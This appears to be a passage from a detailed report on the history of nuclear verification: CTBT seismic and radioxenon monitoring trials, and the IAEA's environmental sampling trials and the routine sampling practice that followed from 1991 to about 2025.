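Analysts still had to correct much of the software's output. By 2000, they were rejecting about half the events it proposed, and they had added about a tenth of the events in the final lists. In May 1996 the centre had two teams analyse the same data independently, and their results differed mainly for events close to the limit of what the network could detect. This result is reassuring about large explosions, but a state that wanted to cheat would try to stay near that limit.

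The negotiators took over the overall design. The Conference on Disarmament's *Rapport du Groupe spécial d'experts scientifiques à la Conférence du désarmement* (1996) lists what the draft treaty had in common with the test:

- a single international data centre;
- a purpose-built network of primary and auxiliary seismic stations;
- national data centres in the participating countries;
- modern communications between them.

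The treaty's planned seismic network had 50 primary and 120 auxiliary stations. Of these, 32 primary and 38 auxiliary stations were already taking part in the GSETT-3 trial. The auxiliary share was low because the trial had used whatever stations were available, and too many of them were in North America, Europe and Australia. The treaty's experts cut the number in those regions and spread the rest more evenly.

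The group also said the system still needed better security, more backup equipment and less expensive communications. It needed procedures for authenticating data too, so that the centre could check that nobody had altered a recording on its way from the station. The tests had relied on volunteers with no reason to cheat, so they were a poor guide to how the system would cope with a state that had one.

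The trials also did not settle how to tell an explosion from an earthquake. After GSETT-2 the group acknowledged that it had not yet addressed this question, although it was crucial for states. *Regional observations of mining blasts by the GSETT-3 seismic monitoring system* notes that GSETT-3 recorded some nuclear explosions, and from 1996 the prototype centre calculated measurements that help to sort events by type. Under the treaty's system, however, states rather than the data centre have to judge what an event was.

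On 20 February 2000 the CTBTO's data centre in Vienna took over the daily work. The Arlington centre was to keep delivering software until early 2002. Many former members of the group joined the CTBTO's staff or its verification working group. Some of the remaining research also continued. According to NORSAR, Frode Ringdal, the group's scientific secretary, organised an effort in 1999 to make the network locate events more accurately, and specialists from about 20 countries took part over five years.

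Ringdal (1996) wrote that seismic monitoring was the most developed of the treaty's four technologies largely because of the group. Ringdal was an insider, but the overlap between the test and the treaty supports this view. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium (2019) reported that VERTIC, a verification research organisation in London, used the group as its precedent when it consulted states about a similar body for nuclear disarmament.

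### Why xenon can reveal an underground explosion

Vibrations can show that something exploded, but radioactive material provides much stronger evidence that the explosion was nuclear. Most of the radioactive products of an underground test stay in the rock unless the test leaks badly. Xenon is more likely to escape because it is a gas that hardly reacts with anything, so it can seep up through cracks. Nuclear fission produces a lot of it. The most useful form, xenon-133, has a half-life of 5.24 days, which is long enough for it to drift to a distant station but too short for it to build up in the air for years.

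Auer, Kumberg and colleagues, in *Ten Years of Development of Equipment for Measurement of Atmospheric Radioactive Xenon*, estimate how sensitive a detector has to be. A one-kiloton underground explosion might release about 10¹⁴ becquerels of xenon-133, where one becquerel is one radioactive decay per second. Over 1,000 kilometres, the typical distance to a station, the air dilutes the gas by a factor of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁸. The concentration on arrival is then

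10¹⁴ Bq × (10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻¹⁴ per m³) = 0.0001 to 1 Bq per m³,

or 0.1 to 1,000 millibecquerels per cubic metre. The CTBTO's Preparatory Commission required detectors to register 1 millibecquerel per cubic metre, which is one decay about every 17 minutes in each cubic metre of air. That covers most of the range but not the faintest cases.

Nuclear reactors and medical-isotope factories also release xenon, so a sensitive detector will produce false alarms unless analysts can recognise these sources. Analysts compare four xenon isotopes, because explosions and civilian plants usually release them in different proportions. The comparison gets harder with time because xenon-135, one of the four, has a half-life of about nine hours, and less than 1% of it remains after three days.

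When North Korea announced a nuclear test in October 2006, several groups detected radioactive xenon. Auer and colleagues call this the most convincing evidence that the explosion was nuclear.

### Four rival designs at Freiburg, 1999 to 2001

Older xenon detectors needed an expert to run them in a laboratory. The treaty's network needed machines that could work unattended at remote sites, and from the mid-1990s, institutes in four countries each developed one.

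| System | Developer | How it collects xenon | How it measures radioactivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIX | Khlopin Radium Institute, Russia | Strongly cooled charcoal | Electrons and gamma rays together |
| ARSA | Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, United States | Strongly cooled charcoal | Electrons and gamma rays together |
| SAUNA | Defence research agency, Sweden | Mildly cooled charcoal | Electrons and gamma rays together |
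| SPALAX | Atomic Energy Commission, France | A membrane that concentrates the xenon, then uncooled charcoal | Gamma rays alone, at high resolution |

In 1999 the commission's staff started a programme to test the four noble gas monitoring systems. The programme later grew into the International Noble Gas Experiment. Germany's Federal Office for Radiation Protection ran the systems side by side in Freiburg between October 1999 and February 2001.

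In the comparison, all four systems sampled the same city air, which showed whether they agreed. The testers also injected xenon mixtures into the air intakes or straight into the detectors. Finally, the German office remeasured some stored samples in its own laboratory as a check independent of the four systems.

The systems' measurements agreed well with each other and with the laboratory's. They were accurate to roughly 10–20%, and the smallest concentrations of xenon-133 the systems could detect were between 0.1 and 1 millibecquerel per cubic metre, so all four met the sensitivity requirement. The developers of the rival systems and their German hosts published the results together in *Intercomparison Experiments of Systems for the Measurement of Xenon Radionuclides* (Auer, Axelsson and colleagues, 2004). The developers had an interest in a good result, but no team could overstate its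 own system's performance without the others noticing.

Running the designs together also made it easier to compare their drawbacks. The plastic detectors in three of them absorbed and retained around 5% of the xenon, which could contaminate the next measurement. The French system avoided this by using an aluminium container, but it was less sensitive to two of the four forms of xenon.

The most important discovery was that a reactor could apparently produce a high ratio of xenon-135 to xenon-133, which scientists had long assumed could come only from a nuclear explosion. In 2000 the Freiburg systems measured a ratio of nearly ten in ordinary air, and other measurements pointed to a reactor starting up. An inspectorate that relied on this ratio alone could have mistaken a power station for a nuclear test and wrongly accused a state. Analysts now also have to consider the other forms of xenon,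 the history of each site and where the wind came from.

### From Freiburg to certified stations

Specialists were close at hand in Freiburg, so the test could not show whether the systems would keep running at remote stations, a question the next phase was meant to answer. Companies began selling the Swedish and French systems, while the Russian institute continued to supply its own. The American system never became a commercial product, though other designs used some of its technology.

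The developers of each type of system first installed and adjusted it at a station, with unrestricted access. The station's own operators and the CTBTO then ran it for at least six months, to test whether it still worked without the developers. The CTBTO installed more systems of that type only after it had passed this test.

Between July 2004 and July 2008 the xenon systems were out of service for 25.9% of their operating days, although the rules allowed at most 15 days a year, or about 4%. Auer and colleagues attribute this mainly to problems with detector cooling, gas handling and software, but also to a repair system that was not yet fully working. On Schauinsland, a mountain near Freiburg, a French system that started in February 2004 was out of service for ten months after its cooling failed in April 2006.

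Schauinsland also provided a longer comparison, because the German office had measured xenon there since 1980. Its results rose and fell with those of the French system but were about 27% lower. The likely cause was the way each side worked out how much air it had sampled. The concentration C is

C = A × 0.087 / V,

where A is the radioactivity of the sample in becquerels, V is the volume of ordinary xenon in it in cubic centimetres, and 0.087 is the number of cubic centimetres of xenon in a cubic metre of air. If one laboratory finds more ordinary xenon in the same sample, it reports a lower concentration. The ratio between two forms of xenon does not change, because V cancels out, so this error matters less for recognising an explosion than for estimating how much gas escaped.

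Such discrepancies are hard to eliminate. Three comparison exercises in 2012 still found a difference of around 30% between two groups of laboratories (Gohla, 2013, *Results of Xenon Laboratory Intercomparison Exercises Performed in 2012*).

Certification came after this testing, because a xenon system has to meet operational requirements as well as detect the gas. It must deliver at least 95% of its data, report within 48 hours and let the CTBTO monitor its condition remotely. The CTBTO was still revising its certification document for xenon equipment in 2008. By October of that year, 16 of the 40 planned systems were sending data to Vienna and six more were being installed. The laboratories that re-measure samples took longer to certify. An Austrian laboratory was the first to be certified for noble gases, in December 2014, according to *Quantification and production of radioxenon* (Lechermann,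 2015).

The organisation still tests new designs beside old ones. A newer system, Xenon International, ran on Schauinsland from July 2021 to January 2022 while the French system measured the same air (Brander, Baur and colleagues, 2022).

The treaty's network has 80 stations that monitor radioactive particles, and the plan is to equip only half of them to monitor xenon as well. The first annual conference of the treaty's members is to decide whether to extend xenon monitoring to the rest, but it cannot meet until the treaty enters into force.

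## Field trials of environmental sampling, 1991 to 1995

In the early 1990s the IAEA began testing environmental sampling, which means collecting dust, soil, water or plants and analysing them for traces of nuclear activity. The method works best at much shorter range than a xenon station, which can detect gas from an explosion a thousand kilometres away. The agency first used environmental sampling in Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991, and then spent 18 months testing it at nuclear sites in 11 countries that had agreed to help.

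### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq was a party to the NPT, and before the war IAEA inspectors visited its Tuwaitha research centre twice a year. They checked two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store. Thorne (1992), in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, put these areas at not much more than a quarter of the site. Elsewhere at Tuwaitha, Iraq had been experimenting with uranium enrichment since 1982.

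Davis and Kay (1992), in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, defended the IAEA by arguing that its safeguards covered only the material a state declared. The agency could ask for a special inspection of other places, but it had never done so, and no government had given it evidence that would justify one in Iraq. Both men had served on the inspection teams after the war, and Kay had worked for the agency.

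Iraq relied mainly on electromagnetic separation to enrich uranium. In a machine called a calutron, a strong magnet bends a beam of charged uranium atoms. The lighter atoms curve more sharply, so the machine can collect them separately. The United States enriched uranium for the Hiroshima bomb this way but soon switched to a more efficient process. Intelligence agencies, the IAEA and independent experts had all overlooked the possibility that another country might use calutrons.

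Under the ceasefire terms of April 1991, inspectors could in theory go anywhere in Iraq. The first team reached Tuwaitha in May and found bombed buildings that Iraqi crews had stripped of equipment. Some buildings showed signs of further wrecking after the bombing, with debris scattered to hide their purpose. Dust is much harder to remove completely than equipment, so the inspectors wiped surfaces with pieces of cloth or paper, called swipes, and collected soil, plants and water.

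The first eight inspections in Iraq produced 464 samples of non-nuclear material, including swipes, leaves, steel and concrete, and 389 of nuclear material. Donohue and Zeisler (1992), who worked on the samples at the IAEA's laboratories near Vienna, wrote that some of the more unusual ones called for new methods of analysis. The fullest account of the results is *Environmental Monitoring for Nuclear Safeguards* (1995), by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. The biggest surprise was uranium altered by enrichment, because Iraq had no known enrichment plant. Some of it contained so little uranium-235 that only electromagnetic or laser separation could explain it. Even then, experts took a while to believe that Iraq had built calutrons, the machines used for electromagnetic separation.

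It is hard to tell how much the samples contributed to the discovery, because all the evidence arrived within about two months and each piece helped inspectors interpret the others. Between the first and second inspections, reconnaissance photographs showed crews digging up large discs near Tuwaitha, and a defector described a huge electromagnetic separation project. On 28 June inspectors chased and photographed a convoy of about 100 trucks carrying the discs, which turned out to be calutron magnets. Iraq declared its enrichment programmes on 7 July. The Office of Technology Assessment believed that the sample analyses had played a key part in breaking down Iraq's cover stories, while Thorne's account of those weeks focuses mostly on the photographs and the chase.

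Samples taken in Iraq could also easily be misleading. A scientist from an American nuclear laboratory apparently carried particles from home and left them at several sites, where inspectors unknowingly collected them. Some samples contained fallout from the 1986 Chernobyl accident. One building was made of concrete with 25 parts per million of natural uranium, close to the level of some ores. Before the IAEA could use the method in countries not under suspicion, it needed to know what samples from an ordinary nuclear site look like and how to keep samples clean.

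### What isotope ratios reveal

Uranium occurs naturally everywhere, so the useful evidence is the proportion of its isotopes (forms of an element that differ in mass) rather than its presence. Almost all natural uranium is 0.7% uranium-235. Enrichment splits it into a product with more uranium-235 and a waste stream, the tails, with less. Uranium with any other proportion has therefore been through enrichment or a reactor.

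A simple balance shows how much waste this leaves. If x stands for the percentage of uranium-235, then for every kilogram of product

tails in kilograms = (x_product − x_feed) / (x_feed − x_tails).

Producing a kilogram of 3% reactor fuel from natural uranium leaves about 6 kilograms of depleted uranium, or tails, if the tails contain 0.3% uranium-235, a typical commercial figure. Producing a kilogram of 90% weapons material leaves about 223 kilograms. Depleted uranium is therefore a good sign of enrichment, but it does not show how far the enrichment went, and it may have come from another plant.

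The product is more revealing. Uranium hexafluoride that leaks from a pipe or pump forms tiny solid particles in moist air. Each particle keeps the enrichment level of the gas that leaked, so the dust in a plant can contain everything from tails to the most enriched uranium the plant ever made. Particles of highly enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235) are strong evidence of undeclared work if they turn up at a plant that supposedly makes only reactor fuel.

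Inspectors can also learn from two rarer uranium isotopes. Uranium-236 forms when uranium-235 absorbs a neutron without splitting. If it is found in an enrichment plant, the plant has handled uranium from used reactor fuel, and someone has probably separated plutonium from that fuel. The proportion of uranium-234 can indicate the enrichment technology, because calutrons and lasers separate it from uranium-235, while most other processes enrich the two together.

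Plutonium is almost entirely man-made. A reactor creates it from uranium-238, and a reprocessing plant extracts it by chopping up the used fuel and dissolving it in acid. The longer fuel stays in the reactor, the more of its plutonium turns into heavier isotopes, so a weapons programme usually takes the fuel out early. The ratio of the isotopes can therefore help to tell apart plutonium made for weapons, plutonium in ordinary spent fuel, and fallout from old bomb tests.

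Reprocessing releases other substances that are hard to contain. The Office of Technology Assessment used figures from the Sellafield plant in Britain to estimate that even a small plant that had emission controls and separated 8 kilograms of plutonium a year would release about 125 grams of iodine-129 and 15 grams of technetium-99. Both last for hundreds of thousands of years or more, so they remain in the environment long after the plant has closed.

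### Bulk analysis and particle analysis

Laboratories can examine a sample in two ways. In bulk analysis, they measure all or a large part of it to get an average. In particle analysis, they pick out individual specks and measure each one. Both usually rely on a mass spectrometer, an instrument that sorts atoms by mass and counts them.

The difference between bulk and particle analysis matters when only a few particles are suspicious. Suppose a swipe holds 1,000 particles of natural uranium and one of 90% enriched uranium, all the same size. The average enrichment is (1,000 × 0.7% + 90%) / 1,001, or 0.79%. A bulk measurement would show that something was wrong, but the sample would look like very slightly enriched uranium. With 100,000 natural particles, the average would be 0.7009%, a relative change of only about a tenth of a percent. A bulk measurement would miss this, because the most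 accurate instrument in common use in 1995 measured the isotope ratio to about half a percent of its value. Particle analysis could identify the enriched particle in either case, provided the analyst found it.

Finding the relevant particles was the difficult part, because a swipe from dirty equipment can hold many thousands of particles. The US Air Force's laboratories fixed the particles to clear plastic and placed them in a nuclear reactor. Neutrons split some of the uranium and plutonium atoms, and the fragments left tracks in the plastic. An analyst could then follow the tracks under a microscope to the particles worth measuring. Russian laboratories relied more on trained observers who studied each particle's shape and structure, which can show how it formed.

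Once the analyst has found a particle, very little material is enough for a measurement. A speck of plutonium a thousandth of a millimetre across contains roughly 10 billion atoms, according to the IAEA Bulletin's *Key Tools for Nuclear Inspections* (2002). In figures gathered by the Office of Technology Assessment, a good mass spectrometer needed about 500 million plutonium atoms for a full isotopic measurement and only 500,000 to detect plutonium.

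Precision still depends on how many atoms of the rarer isotope, uranium-235, the instrument counts. Chance alone gives a relative error of about 1/√n for n atoms, so the error is about 10% for 100 atoms and 1% for 10,000. Measuring a single particle can clearly distinguish uranium enriched to 90% from natural uranium, but it may not be enough to distinguish 3.0% enrichment from 3.2%.

Particle analysis was also slower and more expensive. Even a bulk measurement on the most accurate common type of mass spectrometer could cost several thousand dollars. One purpose of the trials was to learn when the cheaper method was good enough.

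### Programme 93+2

In July 1993 the IAEA started Programme 93+2, a review of its whole safeguards system. The agency aimed to put a proposal to its Board of Governors in March 1995, just before the conference that would decide the NPT's future. Besides environmental sampling, it tested broader declarations by states and unannounced inspections, in which inspectors tried to reach any chosen spot on a site within two hours.

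Twelve sampling trials ran from September 1993 to March 1995, two in Japan and one each in Argentina, Australia, Hungary, Indonesia, the Netherlands, South Africa, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. The sites included reactors, enrichment plants, reprocessing plants and research centres. *IAEA safeguards in the 1990s* (Pellaud and Hooper, 1995) lists three aims: to judge whether the method was practical, effective and affordable, to record the traces that different activities leave, and to work out procedures for collecting and analysing samples. Pellaud headed the safeguards department and Hooper its planning division.

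Inspectors took swipe samples inside and outside buildings and collected soil, plants, water, sediment and aquatic life. They concentrated on the immediate surroundings of each facility. The plans left out large-volume air sampling and the collection of gases, which might have revealed a facility from farther away.

Only about ten inspectors took part in the sampling, and most trained at Oak Ridge in Tennessee. *IAEA monitoring field trials workshop* describes a course held there in March 1994, with lectures and field practice. The course came six months after the sampling in Sweden, so the agency was still working out how to train people during the trials. The Office of Technology Assessment thought an inspector could learn the physical steps in a day or two but would need longer to master the procedures for preventing contamination.

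Under those procedures, inspectors generally worked in pairs, one taking the sample and the other holding the bag. They could not swap roles during the day, because the person who had touched the surface might carry dust to the next bag. They might need new disposable suits and overshoes every day. They also had to clean tools such as trowels between samples and put each sample into two bags.

The samples went first to the IAEA, which coded them so that the laboratories could not tell where they came from. This protected the host's secrets and made the test fairer, because analysts who did not know that a sample came from an enrichment plant would not expect to find enriched uranium in it. Laboratories in Australia, Britain, Canada, Finland, Hungary, Russia and the United States did most of the analysis. Host states could also analyse parallel samples and compare the results.

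The United States spent $6–8 million on this work over three fiscal years, and its national laboratories did many of the bulk analyses. Lawrence Livermore alone analysed more than 200 samples. The Air Force did most of the particle analysis, which few if any other countries could do as precisely. Hosts therefore had to trust a foreign military service with samples from their sites, although the codes hid where each sample came from. The IAEA was already building its own clean laboratory so that it could at least confirm important findings independently.

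### Results from Sweden, South Africa, Australia and Argentina

The Swedish trial, in September 1993, tested how far away inspectors could detect nuclear operations. They took samples at 30 places along the coast near three nuclear power stations, a research centre and a fuel factory, starting at each facility's discharge pipe and working outwards for 20–30 kilometres in both directions. In the water and sediment, they found signs of nuclear operations up to 20 kilometres away, depending on the currents. One sign was cobalt-60, which forms when steel in a reactor absorbs neutrons and has a half-life of 5.3 years.

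A large water sample taken near the research centre contained a minute amount of plutonium. Its isotopes showed that it came from fuel that had spent a long time in a reactor, which matched the centre's work on spent fuel. Sediment from other places contained only plutonium from fallout. The measurements could therefore distinguish the local source from worldwide fallout.

The trial in South Africa came closer to testing the method on a weapons programme. At Pelindaba, one closed plant had made highly enriched uranium for the country's nuclear weapons, which South Africa had since given up, and another had made reactor fuel. In early 1994, swipes clearly showed both the enrichment process and the levels it had reached. Vegetation also contained faint traces of enrichment, even well away from the buildings. Most usefully, particles from the process area, side rooms and outside the buildings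 showed a similar range of enrichment, so an inspector who could not enter the process hall might learn much the same from samples taken in a corridor.

Inspectors visited the Lucas Heights research laboratories in Australia in April 1994. One building had housed a small centrifuge project, dismantled 14 years earlier, and swipes still revealed the enrichment work. Other swipes identified the materials that the laboratories had put in a reactor to make a medical isotope. Such traces help inspectors reconstruct a site's past, but their persistence makes it harder to tell whether an activity is still going on.

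The Pilcaniyeu plant in Argentina was a harder case because it had enriched uranium to only 1.2%, much closer to natural uranium than ordinary reactor fuel is. In May 1994 inspectors took swipes in five places inside the plant, soil and vegetation at nine places around the site, and samples from a river upstream and downstream. Particles from the swipes, soil and vegetation showed depleted, natural and slightly enriched uranium, as the plant's history would suggest.

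Results were weaker in the sea off Japan, where the water had diluted the traces so much that the samples revealed little. Streams worked better. Experience across all the trials also showed that the best kind of sample depends on the facility:

| Facility | Samples that worked well | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor | Water taken on the site | Fallout or medical isotopes could hide a small reactor |
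| Enrichment plant | Swipes, lichens and moss | Traces are hard to find in water |
| Reprocessing plant | Several kinds, because it releases many substances | A small hidden plant would be visible only from much closer than a large one |
| Research laboratory | Swipes inside the building | Traces outside reached several kilometres at most |

Vegetation gathered 30 kilometres from Dounreay, in the north of Scotland, showed clear signs of reprocessing. But Dounreay was a very large source, and the Office of Technology Assessment thought a small secret facility probably could not be detected from so far away.

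### The surprises

Detecting traces of enrichment at an enrichment plant is a fairly easy test. The unexpected findings were more informative because the inspectors did not know the answers beforehand.

At Lucas Heights, samples showed that some uranium was more depleted than the Australians had declared, with as little as 0.3% uranium-235. This suggested that the centrifuges had done more enrichment than the records showed, but investigators found an innocent reason for the gap in the declaration. The operators had fed the machines depleted uranium in their first tests, and because this feed already contained less uranium-235 than natural uranium, the tails contained less still.

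At Oak Ridge, samples from the K-25 enrichment plant contained plutonium, which an enrichment plant does not make. Many years earlier, the plant had re-enriched uranium recovered from used fuel at Hanford, in Washington State, and small amounts of plutonium had come with it. The method had again detected something the inspectors did not know about, but they could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion, because the plutonium came from reprocessing elsewhere.

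Other findings remained unexplained. In Hungary, inspectors found more radioactive caesium in river sediment downstream of the reactor than upstream, which pointed to leaking fuel. A leak should also have left cobalt-60, as in Sweden, but they found none with the caesium. Chernobyl fallout could have settled unevenly along the river, or the inspectors could have chosen poor places to sample. More samples might have resolved the question, but it was still open in September 1995.

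The most troubling case was a single particle of uranium enriched to 30%, found at a site that the Office of Technology Assessment does not name. The particle had no connection with anything done there, and an earlier visitor may have brought it in. If it had been found in a real inspection rather than a cooperative trial, it could have started an international dispute.

Pellaud and Hooper wrote that the sampling methods had effectively prevented contamination between samples. Six months later, the Office of Technology Assessment reported that contamination had occurred several times at the laboratories, and it considered contamination the most likely cause of most anomalies. Both could be right, because even with effective sampling methods, a clean swipe can still pick up stray particles in a laboratory.

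Neither account gives a contamination rate, so the chance of a false alarm is unknown. If, hypothetically, one sample in 100 picked up a stray particle, an inspection with 50 samples would have about a 40% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) of at least one false alarm. Taking several swipes from the same surface helps if the contamination came from a glove or a laboratory bench, because it is unlikely to affect all of them. It does not help if a visitor had spread the particles on the floor before the inspectors arrived, because all the swipes could then give the same misleading result.

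### How far the trials support detection of hidden sites

The trials give good evidence that sampling can reveal what has happened inside or close to a known facility. They covered many types of plant and several kinds of sample, and the laboratories worked from coded samples. Laboratories that analysed parts of the same sample reported consistent results. Sampling in Australia and at Oak Ridge also produced unexpected results that were later explained. These strengthen the evidence because the laboratories could not have obtained them by simply confirming what the hosts had declared.

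The published evidence from the trials is incomplete because the IAEA could release results only with the host country's approval. By 1995, detailed findings were available for just four countries. The Office of Technology Assessment relied largely on Pellaud and Hooper for these findings and on interviews with IAEA staff for much of the rest. Its report is a careful outside assessment, but it does not independently confirm the measurements.

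The trials also could not measure how often sampling would miss a violation. All the hosts had invited the inspectors, and none had a reason to filter its air, store its waste or clean its buildings before they came. A small enrichment plant with good filters, making enough uranium for one or two bombs a year, could be quite difficult to detect. Sampling could not reveal a reprocessing plant that a state had built but not yet used, because such a plant would have released nothing.

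The inspectors in these trials always knew where to start, so the trials did not test the search for a hidden facility. The Swedish result gives little indication of whether inspectors sampling an entire coastline would detect material from a small reactor and trace it back to the source.

IAEA staff told the Office of Technology Assessment that routine sampling in the 1980s would easily have exposed Iraq's weapons work. This is plausible for Tuwaitha, because the secret laboratories stood near the buildings that inspectors visited. But the main enrichment plant was at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, where the IAEA had never inspected, and swipe samples from Tuwaitha could not have located it. If Iraq had known about the method, it might also have kept the early experiments away from Tuwaitha. Moving them would have made the programme more expensive and perhaps easier to spot in other ways, so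 sampling at known sites could still have been useful.

Pellaud and Hooper nevertheless called the method a powerful tool for detecting undeclared activities, without limiting this claim to known sites. Kuhn, Fischer and Ryjinski, who also worked for the IAEA, looked back on the trials in 2001 in *Environmental Sampling for IAEA Safeguards*. They concluded more narrowly that samples from the immediate surroundings of a nuclear site could give more assurance that nothing undeclared was happening at that site. Their conclusion fits the evidence better.

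Pellaud and Hooper concluded that laboratories could screen samples with bulk analysis and reserve the more expensive particle analysis for suspicious ones, since the two methods had given consistent results. But the Office of Technology Assessment notes that the methods agreed in direct comparisons of samples rich in particles. A sample with one enriched speck among 100,000 natural ones might pass the bulk test and never undergo particle analysis. Screening is reasonable when there are too many samples to examine closely, but it gives up some of the sensitivity of particle analysis.

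The Office of Technology Assessment expected sampling at known sites to add only modest costs, because inspectors could take samples during visits they were already making. But the safeguards budget had not grown in nine years, so the IAEA would have to save money elsewhere. One idea was to check spent fuel less often than every three months in countries where sampling showed no sign of reprocessing. This carried some risk because sampling would not detect an idle reprocessing plant or spent fuel that a state had sent abroad.

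Governments also worried that news of inspectors finding plutonium near a reactor might alarm the public, even if the amount was harmless, and complicate the plant's licence. They also feared that dust from a fuel factory might reveal commercial secrets. States with advanced laboratories did not want to disclose methods they had developed for their own intelligence work. The IAEA could reduce some of these concerns by keeping samples anonymous and results confidential.

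The Board still approved sampling at known sites in 1995. For hidden sites, the IAEA was already discussing further trials with Canada and several Scandinavian countries. These would focus more on rivers, which carry material downstream and so allow inspectors to trace it to its source. Tests in a country with nuclear weapons would be especially useful, and Britain was one possibility. But the method had proved so sensitive that such trials would need careful design to avoid revealing the host's weapons secrets.

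## Environmental sampling after approval, 1995 to 2026

The IAEA's field trials ended in March 1995, and inspectors took the first environmental samples for regular safeguards ten months later. The ABACC-Cristallini method, by comparison, took eight years to reach its main trial. But environmental sampling did not become part of ordinary inspections until 1998, because the agency first had to build a laboratory, qualify other laboratories and learn what dust is normal at each site. Wide-area environmental sampling, which is meant to find hidden facilities, has never become routine.

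### From approval to routine sampling

In late March 1995 the Board of Governors endorsed the general direction of Programme 93+2 and asked the secretariat for specific proposals. Later that year it approved environmental sampling as a safeguards measure.

Sample collection began in January 1996 at enrichment plants and at sites with hot cells, the shielded rooms where operators handle highly radioactive material by remote control. A state could use either kind of site to make weapons material under cover of legitimate work. The Office of Technology Assessment had suggested starting with perhaps 50 critical facilities, a manageable number but large enough that no state could complain of discrimination.

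The early visits produced baselines, which are records of what inspectors normally find at a site. The agency compares later samples with these baselines. Inspectors wiped the surfaces most likely to hold traces of past and present work. Evaluators then compared the laboratory results with the operations the state had declared, and the agency discussed any inconsistencies with the state. By June 1998, inspectors had taken more than 1,100 swipe samples at over 65 facilities. The number of facilities sampled reached 81 by the end of 1999, according to Kuhn and Fischer's *Environmental Sampling Information*, and 104 by mid-2001.

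Once a facility had a baseline, the agency could decide how much sampling it needed during ordinary inspections. This routine sampling started in 1998.

Existing comprehensive safeguards agreements allowed sampling only where inspectors had access, during inspections and visits to check a facility's design. The Model Additional Protocol of 1997 extended sampling to research sites and factories that hold no nuclear material, and to places the state has not declared. Inspectors took the first sample under an additional protocol in April 1998, when the agency had been sampling for two years.

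### A clean laboratory and a network of others

The IAEA already analysed samples of nuclear material at Seibersdorf, near Vienna. These samples contain so much uranium or plutonium that a trace from one could ruin an environmental sample, so the agency built a separate clean laboratory there. Parts of it have "Class 100" air, which contains no more than 100 particles of half a micrometre or larger per cubic foot.

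The Office of Technology Assessment put the cost of the laboratory building at $3 million, half of it paid by the United States, and the cost of the equipment at about $2 million, paid from the IAEA's regular budget. The laboratory needed only two professionals and two technicians, and the United States lent an expert for two years to help design and build it. The whole project cost less than the $6–8 million the United States had spent on the trials.

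The IAEA Bulletin gives three reasons for using laboratories besides the agency's own: some methods are too expensive for the agency to set up itself, there are sometimes more samples than its staff can handle, and a second laboratory can check the first one's results. The agency initially certified specialised laboratories in four member states.

According to the IAEA, the network had 26 laboratories by 2025, in 13 countries and the European Commission. Some of them analyse only nuclear material. In *Life cycle of a sample*, Wagman counts 16 outside laboratories that analyse environmental samples.

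Contamination had been the main weakness of the field trials, so the agency built checks into each stage. Its clean laboratory packs the sampling kits, and inspectors keep control of them at all times. A standard kit contains seven cotton cloths in separate bags, two pairs of clean-room gloves and a form with instructions. It also provides a control swipe, which can reveal contamination present before sampling began.

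When the samples come back, staff screen them for radioactivity without opening the bags and replace site names with codes. They also add test samples that the outside laboratories cannot tell from real ones. Some are blanks, to check whether a laboratory reports uranium that isn't there, and others contain a known amount of material, to check whether the laboratory misses it.

With enough blanks, the agency can estimate the rate of false alarms, which the field trials left unknown. A laboratory with a 1% false alarm rate would have only about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of reporting nothing in 300 blanks in a row, so a laboratory that does this probably has a lower rate. The agency also needs the control swipes, because blanks prepared in Seibersdorf cannot reveal contamination picked up at the site.

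If a result conflicts with a state's declaration, the laboratory can recheck the result, the agency can have an archived sample analysed, or inspectors can return to collect more samples.

The database took longer to set up than the laboratory. Kuhn and colleagues report that the agency began with a simple Microsoft Access file and found it difficult to move to a larger Oracle system. The new database entered use in early 2000, four years after collection began. Evaluators could use it to compare results by country, type of facility and laboratory, but they still had to type database commands for complex searches.

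### How practice changed the method

Swipes became the preferred sample in routine use among the kinds tested in the trials. A cotton cloth 10 centimetres square is much easier to ship than a kilogram of soil or a litre of water, the cotton contains very little uranium, and several swipes can be taken from the same surface. Inspectors also had access to the buildings, where the traces are less diluted than outside.

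At first inspectors took many samples from single points. They later switched mainly to composite samples, each collected over a larger area, which meant fewer samples for the laboratories. Kuhn and colleagues say this did not reduce sensitivity, which is plausible for particle analysis. But a composite sample gives less information about where in the room an unusual particle came from, so inspectors may have to return to find out.

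Inspectors collected about 37 samples a month until June 1998 and about 25 a month over the next three years, even though routine sampling had begun. Composite sampling probably contributed to the drop, but the agency was also adding new facilities more slowly.

Hot cells needed a different sampling tool, and the first version was too large. It required a lot of lead shielding for shipment and did not fit the pneumatic tubes that many facilities use to move small containers in and out. On the advice of one hot cell's operator, the agency replaced it with small cellulose wipes in plastic bottles that could travel through the tubes. Inspectors used the new kit successfully in every hot-cell facility they sampled. The operator knew about the tubes and the shielding, which a laboratory designing a sampling tool might easily overlook.

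Pellaud and Hooper proposed screening samples with bulk analysis first, but the laboratories did not do this. By 2021 they were using particle analysis on every sample and often adding bulk analysis in parallel, according to the IAEA's *How Environmental Sampling Helps Verify the Peaceful Use of Nuclear*.

### Telling old particles from new

A baseline can contain traces of work that ended long ago, as it did at Lucas Heights. If a plant's dust already contains highly enriched uranium from an old, declared project, a few new particles with the same enrichment will not stand out.

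Analysts can solve this problem if they can tell how old a particle is. Plutonium fresh from a reprocessing plant contains almost no americium, but one of its isotopes, plutonium-241, steadily decays into americium-241 with a half-life of 14.3 years. The time since someone last purified the plutonium is approximately

t = (14.3 years / ln 2) × ln(1 + R),

where R is the number of americium-241 atoms for each remaining atom of plutonium-241. If R is 0.5, the plutonium is about 8.4 years old. A state that said it had stopped reprocessing 20 years ago would have to explain that result. The formula assumes that the purification removed all the americium, and it ignores the much slower decay of americium itself.

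Uranium is harder to date because it decays so slowly. Analysts can look for thorium-230, which forms as uranium-234 decays, but uranium-234 has a half-life of about 245,000 years. After 20 years, a particle of highly enriched uranium with 10 billion atoms, 1% of them uranium-234, contains only about 5,700 atoms of thorium-230, and a mass spectrometer counts only a fraction of the atoms in a sample. In 2025 the IAEA's laboratory and others in the network were still developing this technique.

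### Rising demand

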